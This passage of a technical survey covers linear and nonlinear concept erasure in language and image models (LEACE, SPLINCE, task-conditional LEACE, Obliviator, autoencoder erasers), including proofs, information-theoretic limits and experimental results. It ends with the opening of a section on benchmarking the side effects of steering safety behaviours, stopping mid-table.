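Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of the concept can use them to achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, such as squared error or the loss used in logistic regression. *LEACE* proved that this is true exactly when the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept.

For a yes-or-no concept, the proof has two halves:

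1. **Equal means give guardedness.** If the means are equal, any linear predictor has the same average output in both groups. Replacing each output with its group's average cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Every output is now the same constant, so the best constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.
2. **Unequal means break guardedness.** Let the means differ by *δ*, and let a share *p* of examples have the concept. The covariance between the activations and the concept label is then *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. The projection of an activation on *δ* therefore correlates with the label, and a regression on this projection has a lower squared error than a constant guess.

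An eraser must therefore reduce the representation's covariance with the concept to zero. If it only shrinks the concept's direction, a new probe can still detect the concept by using larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that shrinks directions in this way on three language models and seven concepts. Newly fitted probes had an average balanced accuracy of 0.893 both with and without the filter.

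The guarantee covers only the examples used to fit the eraser, and it concerns expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose a readout takes the values −1, −1 and 2 with the concept and 1, 1 and −2 without it. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies four of the six examples correctly. Nonlinear probes may recover much more of the concept.

### The smallest change that erases a concept

Many projections make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change. It turns an activation *h* into:

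*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁻¹*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the mean activation. The formula has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Multiplying the centred activation, *h* − *μ*, by *W* = *Σ*^(−1/2), where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations, makes the variance equal in every direction.
2. **Project.** Let *c* be the covariance vector of the activations with the concept label. *P* picks out the part of the whitened activation that lies along *Wc*.
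3. **Unwhiten.** *W*⁻¹ returns this part to the original coordinates, and LEACE subtracts it from *h*.

For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *c* × [*cᵀΣ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) / *cᵀΣ*⁻¹*c*]

The vector *Σ*⁻¹*c* is the direction of the best least-squares probe, and *c* points along the difference of means. LEACE thus uses the probe to work out how much to remove, and removes it along the difference of means.

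In the two-dimensional example, two rounds of INLP cause a mean squared change of 5, which is the total variance. Projecting out (2, 1) orthogonally causes a change of 3.4, and LEACE causes a change of 2.5. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line, but LEACE can change the points less by projecting onto a different line that keeps more of the variance. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that ordinary ablation of a difference-of-means direction is the special case of LEACE for activations that are already centred and whitened.

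The method in *LEACE* erased the 18 parts of speech from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. After the method erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasing part of speech at every layer of a language model did far more damage than removing random subspaces of the same size. *LEACE* fitted each layer's eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had changed. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions raised the loss to 3.24.

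*LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on part of speech. That is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on the eraser, and LEACE may have damaged more than part-of-speech information. In Pythia-6.9B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should be able to do at least that well.

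### What goes with a correlated concept

In whitened coordinates, erasing one concept weakens another by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of ablating one of two overlapping directions. Let *c* = (1, 0) be the whitened covariance vector for the user's belief and *t* = (0.6, 0.8) the one for truth. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. LEACE sets the first coordinate of every activation to zero, which turns *t* into (0, 0.8) and leaves 80% of truth's covariance with the activations.

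The variance a linear predictor can explain is proportional to the squared length of this vector, so it falls to 64% of its original value. A linear probe that explained half the variation in truth before erasure would explain 32% afterwards.

The cosine here is the correlation between the outputs of the best linear probes for the two concepts, and a developer can compute it before erasing anything. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses a closely related measure called interference, the share of one concept's linear readability that disappears when LEACE erases another. When readability is measured by squared error, interference in the example is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, the square of the cosine.

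### Keeping the task covariance

LEACE protects the activations as a whole and takes no account of which other concepts matter. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their eraser, SPLINCE, brings the covariance with the concept to zero and leaves the covariance with a chosen task label exactly as it was. Among the linear maps that do both, it makes the smallest change:

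*P* = *W*⁻¹*V*(*UᵀV*)⁻¹*UᵀW*

The columns of *U* span the whitened directions orthogonal to the concept. The columns of *V* span the task direction and every direction orthogonal to both the concept and the task.

In the example, *U* is (0, 1) and *V* is (0.6, 0.8), so SPLINCE turns a whitened activation (*h₁*, *h₂*) into (0.75*h₂*, *h₂*). This sends *c* to zero and leaves *t* at (0.6, 0.8). The projection is oblique because it moves activations in a direction that is not perpendicular to the line they land on.

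The price is a larger change. LEACE moves each activation by *h₁*, with a mean square of 1. SPLINCE moves it by *h₁* − 0.75*h₂*, with a mean square of 1 + 0.75² = 1.56. In general, the change is 1/(1 − cosine²) times as large as with LEACE, and SPLINCE has no solution if the two vectors are parallel:

| Cosine between concept and task | Length of task covariance left by LEACE | Mean squared change from SPLINCE, relative to LEACE |
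|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 5.26 |

SPLINCE doesn't recover any information that LEACE loses, because the first coordinate of its output is a scaled copy of the second. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained after erasure, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions with either eraser. SPLINCE can help only when there is such a penalty, or when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model.

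Holstege and colleagues tested the first case on biographies, with gender as the concept and being a professor as the task. They varied how strongly the two were associated in the training data. When 90% of the biographies were of either male professors or women in other professions, LEACE left only 7% of the squared length of the task covariance. SPLINCE kept all of it and gave higher accuracy on test data without the association. With all 28 professions and the natural, weaker associations, the methods performed almost equally, and both had 81.1% accuracy without retraining.

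For the second case, they gave Llama models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. Each profession had a score for stereotype, which is high for "plumber", and one for factual gender, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds rise for each additional point on either score. A factor of 1 means no effect:

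| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both erasers nearly removed the effect of stereotype, and SPLINCE left a larger effect of factual gender than the other eraser did. But SPLINCE didn't keep that effect at its original size, which shows that layers can respond quite differently even when an eraser exactly preserves the covariance they use. The effect rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3.1. When Holstege and colleagues erased stereotype from the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor for factual gender reached 78, five times its original value.

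On a second task, in which the model had to work out which of two people a pronoun referred to, SPLINCE beat the other erasers in two of three models. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy dropped as SPLINCE was applied to more layers, possibly because it had to preserve the covariance with 40 professions at once.

### Why erasure overall conflicts with erasure within groups

A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy by erasing the user's belief from a model's activations could mean either of two things by erasure. Overall guardedness means that no linear probe can read the belief from the activations across all claims, while guardedness within task groups means that none can read it among only the true claims or only the false ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if belief and truth are associated, the activations can satisfy both definitions only by losing the linear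 signal for truth.

Let *π₁* be the share of true claims among those that users believe, and *π₀* the share among those that they reject. Take any linear score *s* computed from the erased activations, and suppose that guardedness holds within both task groups. The mean of *s* is then some value *g₁* for true claims, whether or not users believe them, and *g₀* for false claims. The mean for each belief group is a mixture of the two:

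- believed claims: *π₁g₁* + (1 − *π₁*)*g₀*
- rejected claims: *π₀g₁* + (1 − *π₀*)*g₀*

Subtracting the second from the first gives (*π₁* − *π₀*)(*g₁* − *g₀*), which must be zero under overall guardedness. Since truth and belief are associated, *π₁* − *π₀* is not zero, so *g₁* must equal *g₀*. This holds for every linear score, so true and false claims have the same mean activation, and no linear probe can tell them apart.

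Suppose that 80% of the claims a user believes are true, but only 20% of the claims they reject are, so the association, *π₁* − *π₀*, is 0.6. A score that averages 1 on true claims and 0 on false ones will average 0.8 on believed claims and 0.2 on rejected ones. To close this gap while keeping true and false claims one unit apart within each belief group, an eraser has to lower the scores of believed claims by 0.6 relative to equally true rejected claims. The score is then biased against claims the user believes, and among equally true claims, it can be used to infer which ones the user believes.

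SPLINCE faces the same conflict because it keeps the task signal and guards the concept overall, so it must leave the concept readable within at least one task group. The conflict may also explain a puzzling result in *LEACE*. The classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and erasing gender from the biographies reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158. Overall guardedness doesn't control this gap, because it compares men and women within the same profession.

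### Predicting the cost before erasing

He and colleagues also used the forced shift to predict how much a linear task probe will lose. They assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in all four combinations of task and concept. In the simplest case, the two task groups are *Δ* standard deviations apart in both concept groups. Within a concept group, the task AUROC is Φ(*Δ*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *β* for the association, the AUROC after erasure for pairs from different concept groups is:

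- Φ((1 − *β*)*Δ*/√2) for pairs that follow the association, such as a true claim that the user believes and a false one that the user rejects
- Φ((1 + *β*)*Δ*/√2) for pairs that go against it

With *Δ* = 2 and *β* = 0.6, the AUROC within a group is 0.92. It falls to 0.71 for pairs that follow the association and rises to 0.99 for pairs that go against it. If half of all claims are true and users believe half of them, pairs that follow the association make up 64% of all pairs, and pairs that go against it make up 4%. If every kind of pair started at 0.92, the overall AUROC would fall to 0.79.

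The prediction needs only the association and the task AUROC within each concept group, both measured before erasure. He and colleagues tested it on face photographs labelled for attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones, using 85 attribute pairs and four image models. The prediction explained 92% to 96% of the variation between attribute pairs in the loss from comparisons across concept groups. A regression on the strength of the association alone explained 41% to 53%.

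On average, AUROC fell by only 0.011 to 0.014 across these comparisons, but by 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

The second test used 19,237 chest radiographs. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for this condition. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the association was 0.77. The method predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons across concept groups, and the actual loss was 0.128. Most of the error arose because guardedness held only approximately for new patients.

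### Erasing within task groups

He and colleagues address this with task-conditional LEACE, which aims for guardedness within each task group instead of overall. It computes the covariance between activations and the concept separately for each group (true claims and false claims in the sycophancy example). It then whitens the activations, projects out both covariance vectors and unwhitens the result. This removes up to two directions, whereas LEACE removes one. Fitting the eraser requires concept and task labels for every example, but the fitted eraser can be applied to unlabeled activations.

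Afterwards, a linear probe can still predict the user's belief, but only as well as truth alone predicts it. This seems the more sensible target for reducing sycophancy, since a model that judges truth well will agree with users who are right.

The table gives AUROCs for the radiographs, using an image model trained on chest radiographs:

| Probe | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
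| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube within diagnosis groups, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss to the linear task probe. It didn't hide the tube better than LEACE on new patients, probably because few images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. Only about 100 examples determined one of the two directions in a 768-dimensional space. When He and colleagues fitted and tested the erasers on the same images, linear probes within the two diagnosis groups scored lower after the conditional version (0.502 and 0.483) than after LEACE (0.564 and 0.530), as the theorem predicts.

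A developer who checked LEACE only with a probe across all the images used to fit it would have missed this remaining signal, because that probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction.

The conditional version is worth using mainly when the association is strong. For the most strongly associated third of face-attribute pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss from comparisons across concept groups, but it slightly increased that loss for the least associated third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

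### How far this applies to language models

The theorem relies only on arithmetic with group means, so it applies to a language model's activations as well as to image embeddings. The predicted drop in performance is less certain to carry over, because it describes a linear probe trained after erasure. In the radiograph test, a small neural network lost only 0.021, while the linear probe lost 0.176. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, but they can't adapt to the erased activations unless someone retrains the model, so its performance could drop by more or less than predicted.

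Pont and Garth provide some evidence from text. They trained classifiers on BERT's representations and measured accuracy in the worst-performing combination of task and concept. On biographies, this accuracy fell from 78.8% before erasure to 59.5% with LEACE and 59.0% with SPLINCE. On a set of online comments, LEACE reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Pont and Garth then trained a transformation to reduce the interference between concept and task before applying LEACE, which raised the figure for biographies to 81.6%. An invertible linear transformation can't change the cosine between whitened covariance vectors, so the gain probably comes from a nonlinear change or from discarding information. They tested classifiers on the transformed representations but did not put them back into a working language model.

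SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE also require the developer to name the task that matters. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, point out that the other concepts an eraser might damage are usually unknown. Their method instead keeps each edit close to the activations that ordinary text produces. They tested it on 13 language models, using probes to measure what remained of the erased concept and the damage to a set of control concepts.

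Most of these experiments evaluate erasure only with probes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* applied LEACE and INLP to language models but generated no text afterwards. The main tests of behaviour, in *LEACE* and by Holstege and colleagues, concern part of speech and gender. In 2023, *LEACE* called for experiments that erase much narrower concepts and check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. The tests of task-conditional LEACE by He and colleagues used only images, so its effect on a model's answers to users who are wrong is unknown.

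## Erasing a concept completely: limits and costs

LEACE prevents any linear probe from detecting a concept, but the later layers of a language model are nonlinear and may still detect it. Complete erasure requires the activations to be statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier can detect it. When two concepts are associated in the data, making the activations independent of one always removes some information about the other. Existing methods usually remove more than this minimum.

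### Why a nonlinear classifier can still read the concept

Suppose a readout is always 0 when the concept is absent, and is −1 or 1, equally often, when it is present. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so the readout is linearly guarded. But a classifier that squares the readout is always right, because the square is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

Matching the mean squares as well would not be enough. If the readout without the concept is 0 half the time and otherwise −√2 or √2, both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. The groups still have no value in common, so a more flexible classifier can separate them perfectly.

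Some nonlinear erasers compute nonlinear features of the activations and then erase the concept linearly from those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this guards only against classifiers that are linear in the same features. They tested five earlier erasers, most of them nonlinear, on BERT's representations of short biographies. Even after the best of these erasers was applied, a nonlinear classifier could predict gender 8 percentage points better than chance, or 14 points better if BERT had been fine-tuned to predict professions.

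### The most an eraser can keep

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a concept, *H*(*A*), is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the probabilities *p* of its possible values. A balanced yes-or-no concept has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*A*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains after learning *A*. The mutual information *I*(*Z*;*A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*Z*) is the number of bits that *Z* provides about *A*, and it is 0 exactly when the two are independent.

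Let an eraser turn an input *X* into an output *Z* that carries no information about concept *A*. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that *Z* then keeps at most *H*(*X*|*A*) bits about *X*. The proof starts from an identity:

*I*(*Z*;*X*) = *I*(*Z*;*A*) + *I*(*Z*;*X*|*A*) − *I*(*Z*;*A*|*X*)

Complete erasure makes *I*(*Z*;*A*), the information the eraser's output *Z* carries about the concept *A*, zero. Because the eraser has access only to its input *X*, *Z* adds nothing about *A* once *X* is known, so *I*(*Z*;*A*|*X*) is also zero. By the chain rule for mutual information, *I*(*Z*;*X*) then equals *I*(*Z*;*X*|*A*), which cannot exceed *H*(*X*|*A*).

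The paper assumes that the inputs, outputs and concept each take a finite number of values, with more possible inputs than concept values. It also assumes disjoint supports, meaning that each input occurs with only one value of the concept. It follows that *H*(*X*|*A*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*A*), so erasing a balanced yes-or-no concept loses at least 1 bit of information. Real data may not have disjoint supports, since the same short biography could describe a man or a woman. The upper limit still holds, because its proof doesn't use this assumption.

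An eraser that always gives the same output for the same input can reach the limit only if the groups have the same distribution apart from the names of the inputs. The paper treats the limit as unreachable otherwise, but an eraser that adds randomness can reach it. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 each occur 50% of the time when the concept is present, and inputs 3 and 4 occur 90% and 10% of the time when it is absent. The eraser can use three outputs that occur 50%, 40% and 10% of the time in both groups. Input 1 always gives the first output, and input 2 is split between the other two. Input 3 is split between the first two, and input 4 always gives the third. The output is then independent of the concept, but anyone who knows both can identify the input.

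One bit may be a small loss for a long text, but the limit doesn't depend on which bits survive. For example, a dataset might contain four equally common biographies, of a male doctor, a female doctor, a male nurse and a female nurse. An eraser that merges the two doctors and merges the two nurses removes gender and keeps 1 bit, the profession. An eraser that merges the male doctor with the female nurse, and the female doctor with the male nurse, also removes gender and keeps 1 bit, but its output carries no information about profession. An eraser can therefore keep as much information as the limit allows and still destroy the concept a developer wanted to protect.

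### What survives of a second concept

The same reasoning limits what the output can carry about a second concept, *B*. Adding *A* to *B* cannot reduce the information that *Z* provides about the pair, so:

*I*(*Z*;*B*) ≤ *I*(*Z*;*A*,*B*) = *I*(*Z*;*A*) + *I*(*Z*;*B*|*A*)

Complete erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The other term is at most *H*(*B*|*A*), so at most *H*(*B*|*A*) bits of information about *B* can survive.

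Suppose concepts *A* and *B* are both balanced and agree in 90% of examples. Predicting *B* from *A* then fails 10% of the time, so *H*(*B*|*A*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. After *A* is completely erased, at most 0.47 of the original 1 bit of information about *B* can remain.

This limit is also somewhat generous, because some of the surviving information about *B* may be usable only by someone who also knows *A*, as with the badly merged biographies. The eraser that best preserves *B* would output its true value whenever the two concepts disagree and in an equal number of cases where they agree, and would output "unknown" in the remaining 80%. That keeps 0.2 bits, and a classifier that guessed on the unknown cases would be right 60% of the time.

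No eraser can allow more than 60% accuracy in predicting *B*. Suppose a classifier answers "yes, this has *B*" for a share *q* of examples. Because its input is independent of *A*, it answers "yes" at the same rate *q* whether or not *A* is present. Among examples with *A*, only 10% lack *B*, so at most *q* + 0.1 of the answers are right. Among examples without *A*, only 10% have *B*, so at most 0.1 + (1 − *q*) are right. The average of these two limits is 0.6 for any *q*.

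| Agreement between *A* and *B* | *H*(*B*\|*A*) | Most information about *B* that can survive | Best accuracy on *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the earlier sycophancy example, the user's belief and the truth agreed for 80% of claims. Erasing the belief completely would therefore limit even a perfect truth classifier to 70% accuracy across all the claims. The conflict theorem for linear erasure has a similar cause, but this limit applies to every eraser and every classifier.

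The loss comes from the association between belief and truth in the data, so neither a better method nor a model that stores the concepts more separately can avoid it. A developer can reduce the loss only by changing the requirement. If the activations have to be independent of belief only on a set of claims where belief and truth are unrelated, they can keep the full bit of information about truth.

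#### Partial erasure

A developer might accept some leakage to keep more of the input. If an eraser has to keep *u* bits about *X*, the smallest possible leakage about *A* lies between two bounds:

max(0, *u* − *H*(*X*|*A*)) ≤ smallest leakage ≤ *u* × *I*(*A*;*X*) / *H*(*X*)

Suppose there are 16 equally likely inputs (4 bits), and half of them have the concept. Up to 3 bits can survive complete erasure. To keep 3.5 bits, the least an eraser can leak about the concept is between 0.5 and 0.875 bits. A crude eraser that passes on the input unchanged seven times out of eight and gives a blank output otherwise keeps 3.5 bits and leaks 0.875.

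If an eraser leaves some information about *A*, the limit on how much it can keep about a second concept *B* rises by the same amount. For example, an eraser that leaks 0.1 bits about *A* can keep at most *H*(*B*|*A*) + 0.1 bits about *B*.

### Measuring nonlinear dependence

Mutual information is hard to estimate from high-dimensional activations, so many erasers use a substitute. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures whether examples with similar activations also tend to have the same concept label. For *n* examples, let *K* be the table of similarities between their activations and *L* the table of similarities between their labels. The usual estimate is:

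HSIC = trace(*KHLH*) / *n*²

Multiplying by *H* subtracts the row or column averages from a table, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC over the full distribution is zero exactly when the activations and the concept are independent. When half the examples have the concept and label similarity is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC is one eighth of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between the activations of examples with the concept and those without it.

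Four readouts from the first example in this section are −1 and 1 with the concept, and 0 and 0 without it. With a kernel that multiplies the two readouts it compares, HSIC is 0, because that kernel can detect only linear dependence. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.355, so HSIC is 0.044.

Akbari and colleagues use HSIC in an eraser called Obliviator, which alternates between two steps:

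1. **Reduce the dependence.** A small neural network transforms the representations. Training lowers the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept, while keeping HSIC high with the original representations and with the network's own input. If the developer has labels for a task, training also keeps HSIC high with those.
2. **Bring out what should stay.** The method looks for nonlinear functions of the network's output that vary most closely with the same things training tried to keep. It considers only functions that have no covariance with the unwanted concept in the training data. The values of the best functions become the input for the next round.

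HSIC sums many kinds of dependence into one number, so the network can lose a weak signal about the task while the total stays high. The functions in step 2 make these weak signals more prominent before the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without these rounds, it never erased gender completely, even with four hidden layers.

That experiment also showed how easily a probe can give a false result. After erasure by the four-layer network, neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, was about 80% accurate. The neural-network probes reached a similar accuracy when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which showed that the information about gender was still present after erasure and the probes had failed to learn it.

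### What complete erasure costs in practice

A trade-off curve plots accuracy on a task against how well classifiers can still predict the erased concept. Akbari and colleagues measured both after each round of Obliviator. They defined leakage as the highest accuracy among ten nonlinear classifiers. Obliviator reduced leakage to roughly chance level on all three main datasets, and kept higher task accuracy than the other methods at every level of leakage.

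One experiment varied the association directly. The task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the concept was the author's race, inferred from dialect. In the 80% condition, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy as Obliviator made race harder to read:

| Accuracy of the best race classifier | 50% (no association) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
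|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Removing nearly all information about race lowered performance by less than one point when there was no association, and by almost 15 points when the association was strongest. Most of the larger drop came after the race classifier's accuracy had already fallen below 75%, so a developer who can tolerate a little leakage may avoid much of it.

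The association explains only part of this loss. On tweets with the same 80% mix, complete erasure would still allow up to 70% accuracy in principle. Obliviator did worse, probably because the representations were already imperfect and because it had no sentiment labels here. Akbari and colleagues also suggest that a skewed sample makes the HSIC estimate less reliable.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a related trade-off with a method that projects representations onto fewer dimensions. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

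#### Do more capable models make erasure cheaper?

Akbari and colleagues compared representations from BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B, using profession as the task and gender as the concept. The curves for BERT and GPT-2 were similar, while erasing gender reduced profession accuracy less with Llama and DeepSeek. Complete erasure using profession labels reduced accuracy only mildly with DeepSeek. They conclude that more capable models represent gender and profession more separately, and that the loss of accuracy depends partly on what a particular model has learned.

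That is plausible, but they inferred the better separation from the curves and did not measure it independently. Results from a newer eraser are also less clear. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced gender accuracy to about 56% for BERT and 57% for DeepSeek, where always guessing "male" would score 53.7%. Profession accuracy fell from 80.5% to about 74% for BERT and from 84.8% to 76.3% for DeepSeek, so the more capable model lost slightly more. Some of DeepSeek's advantage with Obliviator may have come from how well that method suited its representations.

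### An eraser that rebuilds its input

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a representation *x* into a code *z* of 512 numbers, and its decoder rebuilds *x* from *z* and the concept label *c*. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between *z* and *c*. Because the decoder gets the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

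If the code *Z* is independent of the concept *C*, the information it keeps about the input *X* is *H*(*X*|*C*) − *H*(*X*|*Z*,*C*). When the input can be perfectly reconstructed from the code and the concept, the second term is zero, so the code keeps as much information as any eraser could. Obliviator instead uses HSIC to decide what to preserve, and Simai and colleagues show that this is not equivalent to maximizing the information kept. For example, shrinking every code by the same factor changes HSIC but loses no information.

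When gender accuracy on BERT's representations of biographies is reduced to about 56%, the autoencoder keeps profession accuracy at 74%, while Obliviator keeps it at 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. At least 13 points of Obliviator's loss therefore came from the method and not from the association between gender and profession. A trade-off curve shows only what one eraser achieved, so it cannot establish that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

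The theory behind the autoencoder assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using artificial data with three underlying properties. They made the concept increasingly dependent on one property and kept the other two independent of it. The concept stayed unreadable at every level of dependence. The two independent properties remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the third was gradually lost, as the *H*(*B*|*A*) limit requires.

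Erasure on real data was nearly complete. A statistical test never detected any dependence between the code and race in samples of 1,000 tweets. With samples of 5,000 tweets, it detected some dependence in 10 of 20 samples on one dataset and 13 of 20 on the other.

The decoder can also steer a model's output, because giving it a different label from the original produces a representation with the concept changed. To make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic, the researchers added the difference between the decoder's "non-toxic" and "toxic" outputs to the model's final-layer activations. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with a modest loss of relevance to the prompt. The best simpler method scored 0.076, with somewhat less fluent and less relevant text, so the decoder's advantage was small. Stronger steering reduced toxicity to 0.018, but the text drifted further from the prompt.

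Some of that drift may be unavoidable. A prompt's topic alone predicted whether the prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, against 50% by chance. An eraser that removed toxicity completely would have to remove some information about the topic too.

### From stored embeddings to a running model

Most of these experiments erase a concept from stored representations and then train a new classifier on the result. To stop a language model from using a concept, a developer has to put the erased activations back into the model. The model's later layers were trained on activations in their original form, so they cannot use Obliviator's output, which is in a new space.

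The autoencoder can map activations back to the original space, but small errors matter much more there. Simai and colleagues replaced each final-layer activation in Qwen2.5-7B with the decoder's output while the model generated text. Perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept caused similar damage, so the damage came from reconstruction, not from removing toxicity. They therefore steered by adding only a difference to the original activation. This leaves most of that activation in place, so it does not erase the concept.

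The information-theoretic limits also apply to the model's output only if everything that affects the output passes through the erased activations. In a transformer, later layers can recover the concept from the activations of other tokens. Simai and colleagues intervened at the final layer because the model's attention to unmodified tokens partly undid interventions at earlier layers. *LEACE* addressed this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn, which made the model's predictions considerably worse.

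Erasing a concept from each token's activation separately can still leave it recoverable from several activations together. Suppose one activation contains a random bit, and another contains the same bit if the concept is present and the opposite bit if it is absent. Each activation on its own is independent of the concept, but a layer that compares the two can recover the concept exactly. A probe that examines one token at a time would miss this.

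The concept may also survive in the model's weights. Methods for removing knowledge usually leave the token embeddings unedited, although these hold some of that knowledge too. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) added an edit of these embeddings to two existing methods. With this edit, Llama-3.1-8B regained 31% to 33% less accuracy after brief retraining on the removed concept, although the edit changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept.

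## Side effects of steering safety behaviours

A steered model can write fluently and still behave in ways its developer did not intend. Steering a model to invent fewer facts might also make it flatter users more or change its answers to political questions, and the developer would notice only after testing for these changes.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, ran such tests with 18 datasets covering nine safety perspectives. They report side effects in seven groups:

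- refusal of harmful requests
- hallucination, which is intrinsic if the model contradicts a text the user supplied, and extrinsic if it states facts without support
- bias, both implicit stereotyping and explicit agreement with toxic statements
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy, posing as a human and prolonging the conversation
- normative judgement, which covers everyday moral questions and political views
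- epistemic integrity, such as avoiding common misconceptions
- reasoning

Researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. For each aim, they used five steering methods and measured other behaviours as well as the targeted one.

### Measuring intended and unintended changes

Let *y* be the model's score on a dataset before steering and *y′* its score afterwards. The benchmark has two summary scores:

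effectiveness = average of (*y′* − *y*) over the datasets for the steered behaviour

entanglement = √(average of (*y′* − *y*)² over all the other datasets)

Suppose steering changes four other scores by −8, −4, +4 and +2 points. The squares of these changes are 64, 16, 16 and 4, which average 25, so entanglement is the square root of 25, or 5 points. The plain average of the changes is only −1.5 points, because the gains cancel half of the losses.

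Squaring prevents this cancellation but discards the sign. Entanglement would still be 5 if all four changes were improvements. It would also be 5 if one score fell by 10 points and the other three stayed the same, which a developer might consider much worse.

Changes can also cancel out within a dataset before the formula squares anything. If steering corrects 20% of the answers and makes another 20% wrong, the score doesn't change. This could realistically happen, because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the same vector can push some inputs strongly in the intended direction and others in the opposite direction. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that aggregate scores can also hide a failure to produce the intended effect. Steering against social bias suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, but in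 fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

To separate losses from improvements, Siu and colleagues split entanglement² into the sum of harm² and benefit². Harm² is the average squared change with every improvement counted as zero, and benefit² is the same average with every loss counted as zero. In the example, harm² is (64 + 16)/4 = 20 and benefit² is (16 + 4)/4 = 5, so losses account for 80% of entanglement².

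Of the 990 measured changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes accounted for 84.3% of the squared entanglement, so they were larger on average as well as more common. The table shows entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as better.

| Affected behaviour | Steered to refuse less | Steered to hallucinate less | Steered to show less bias |
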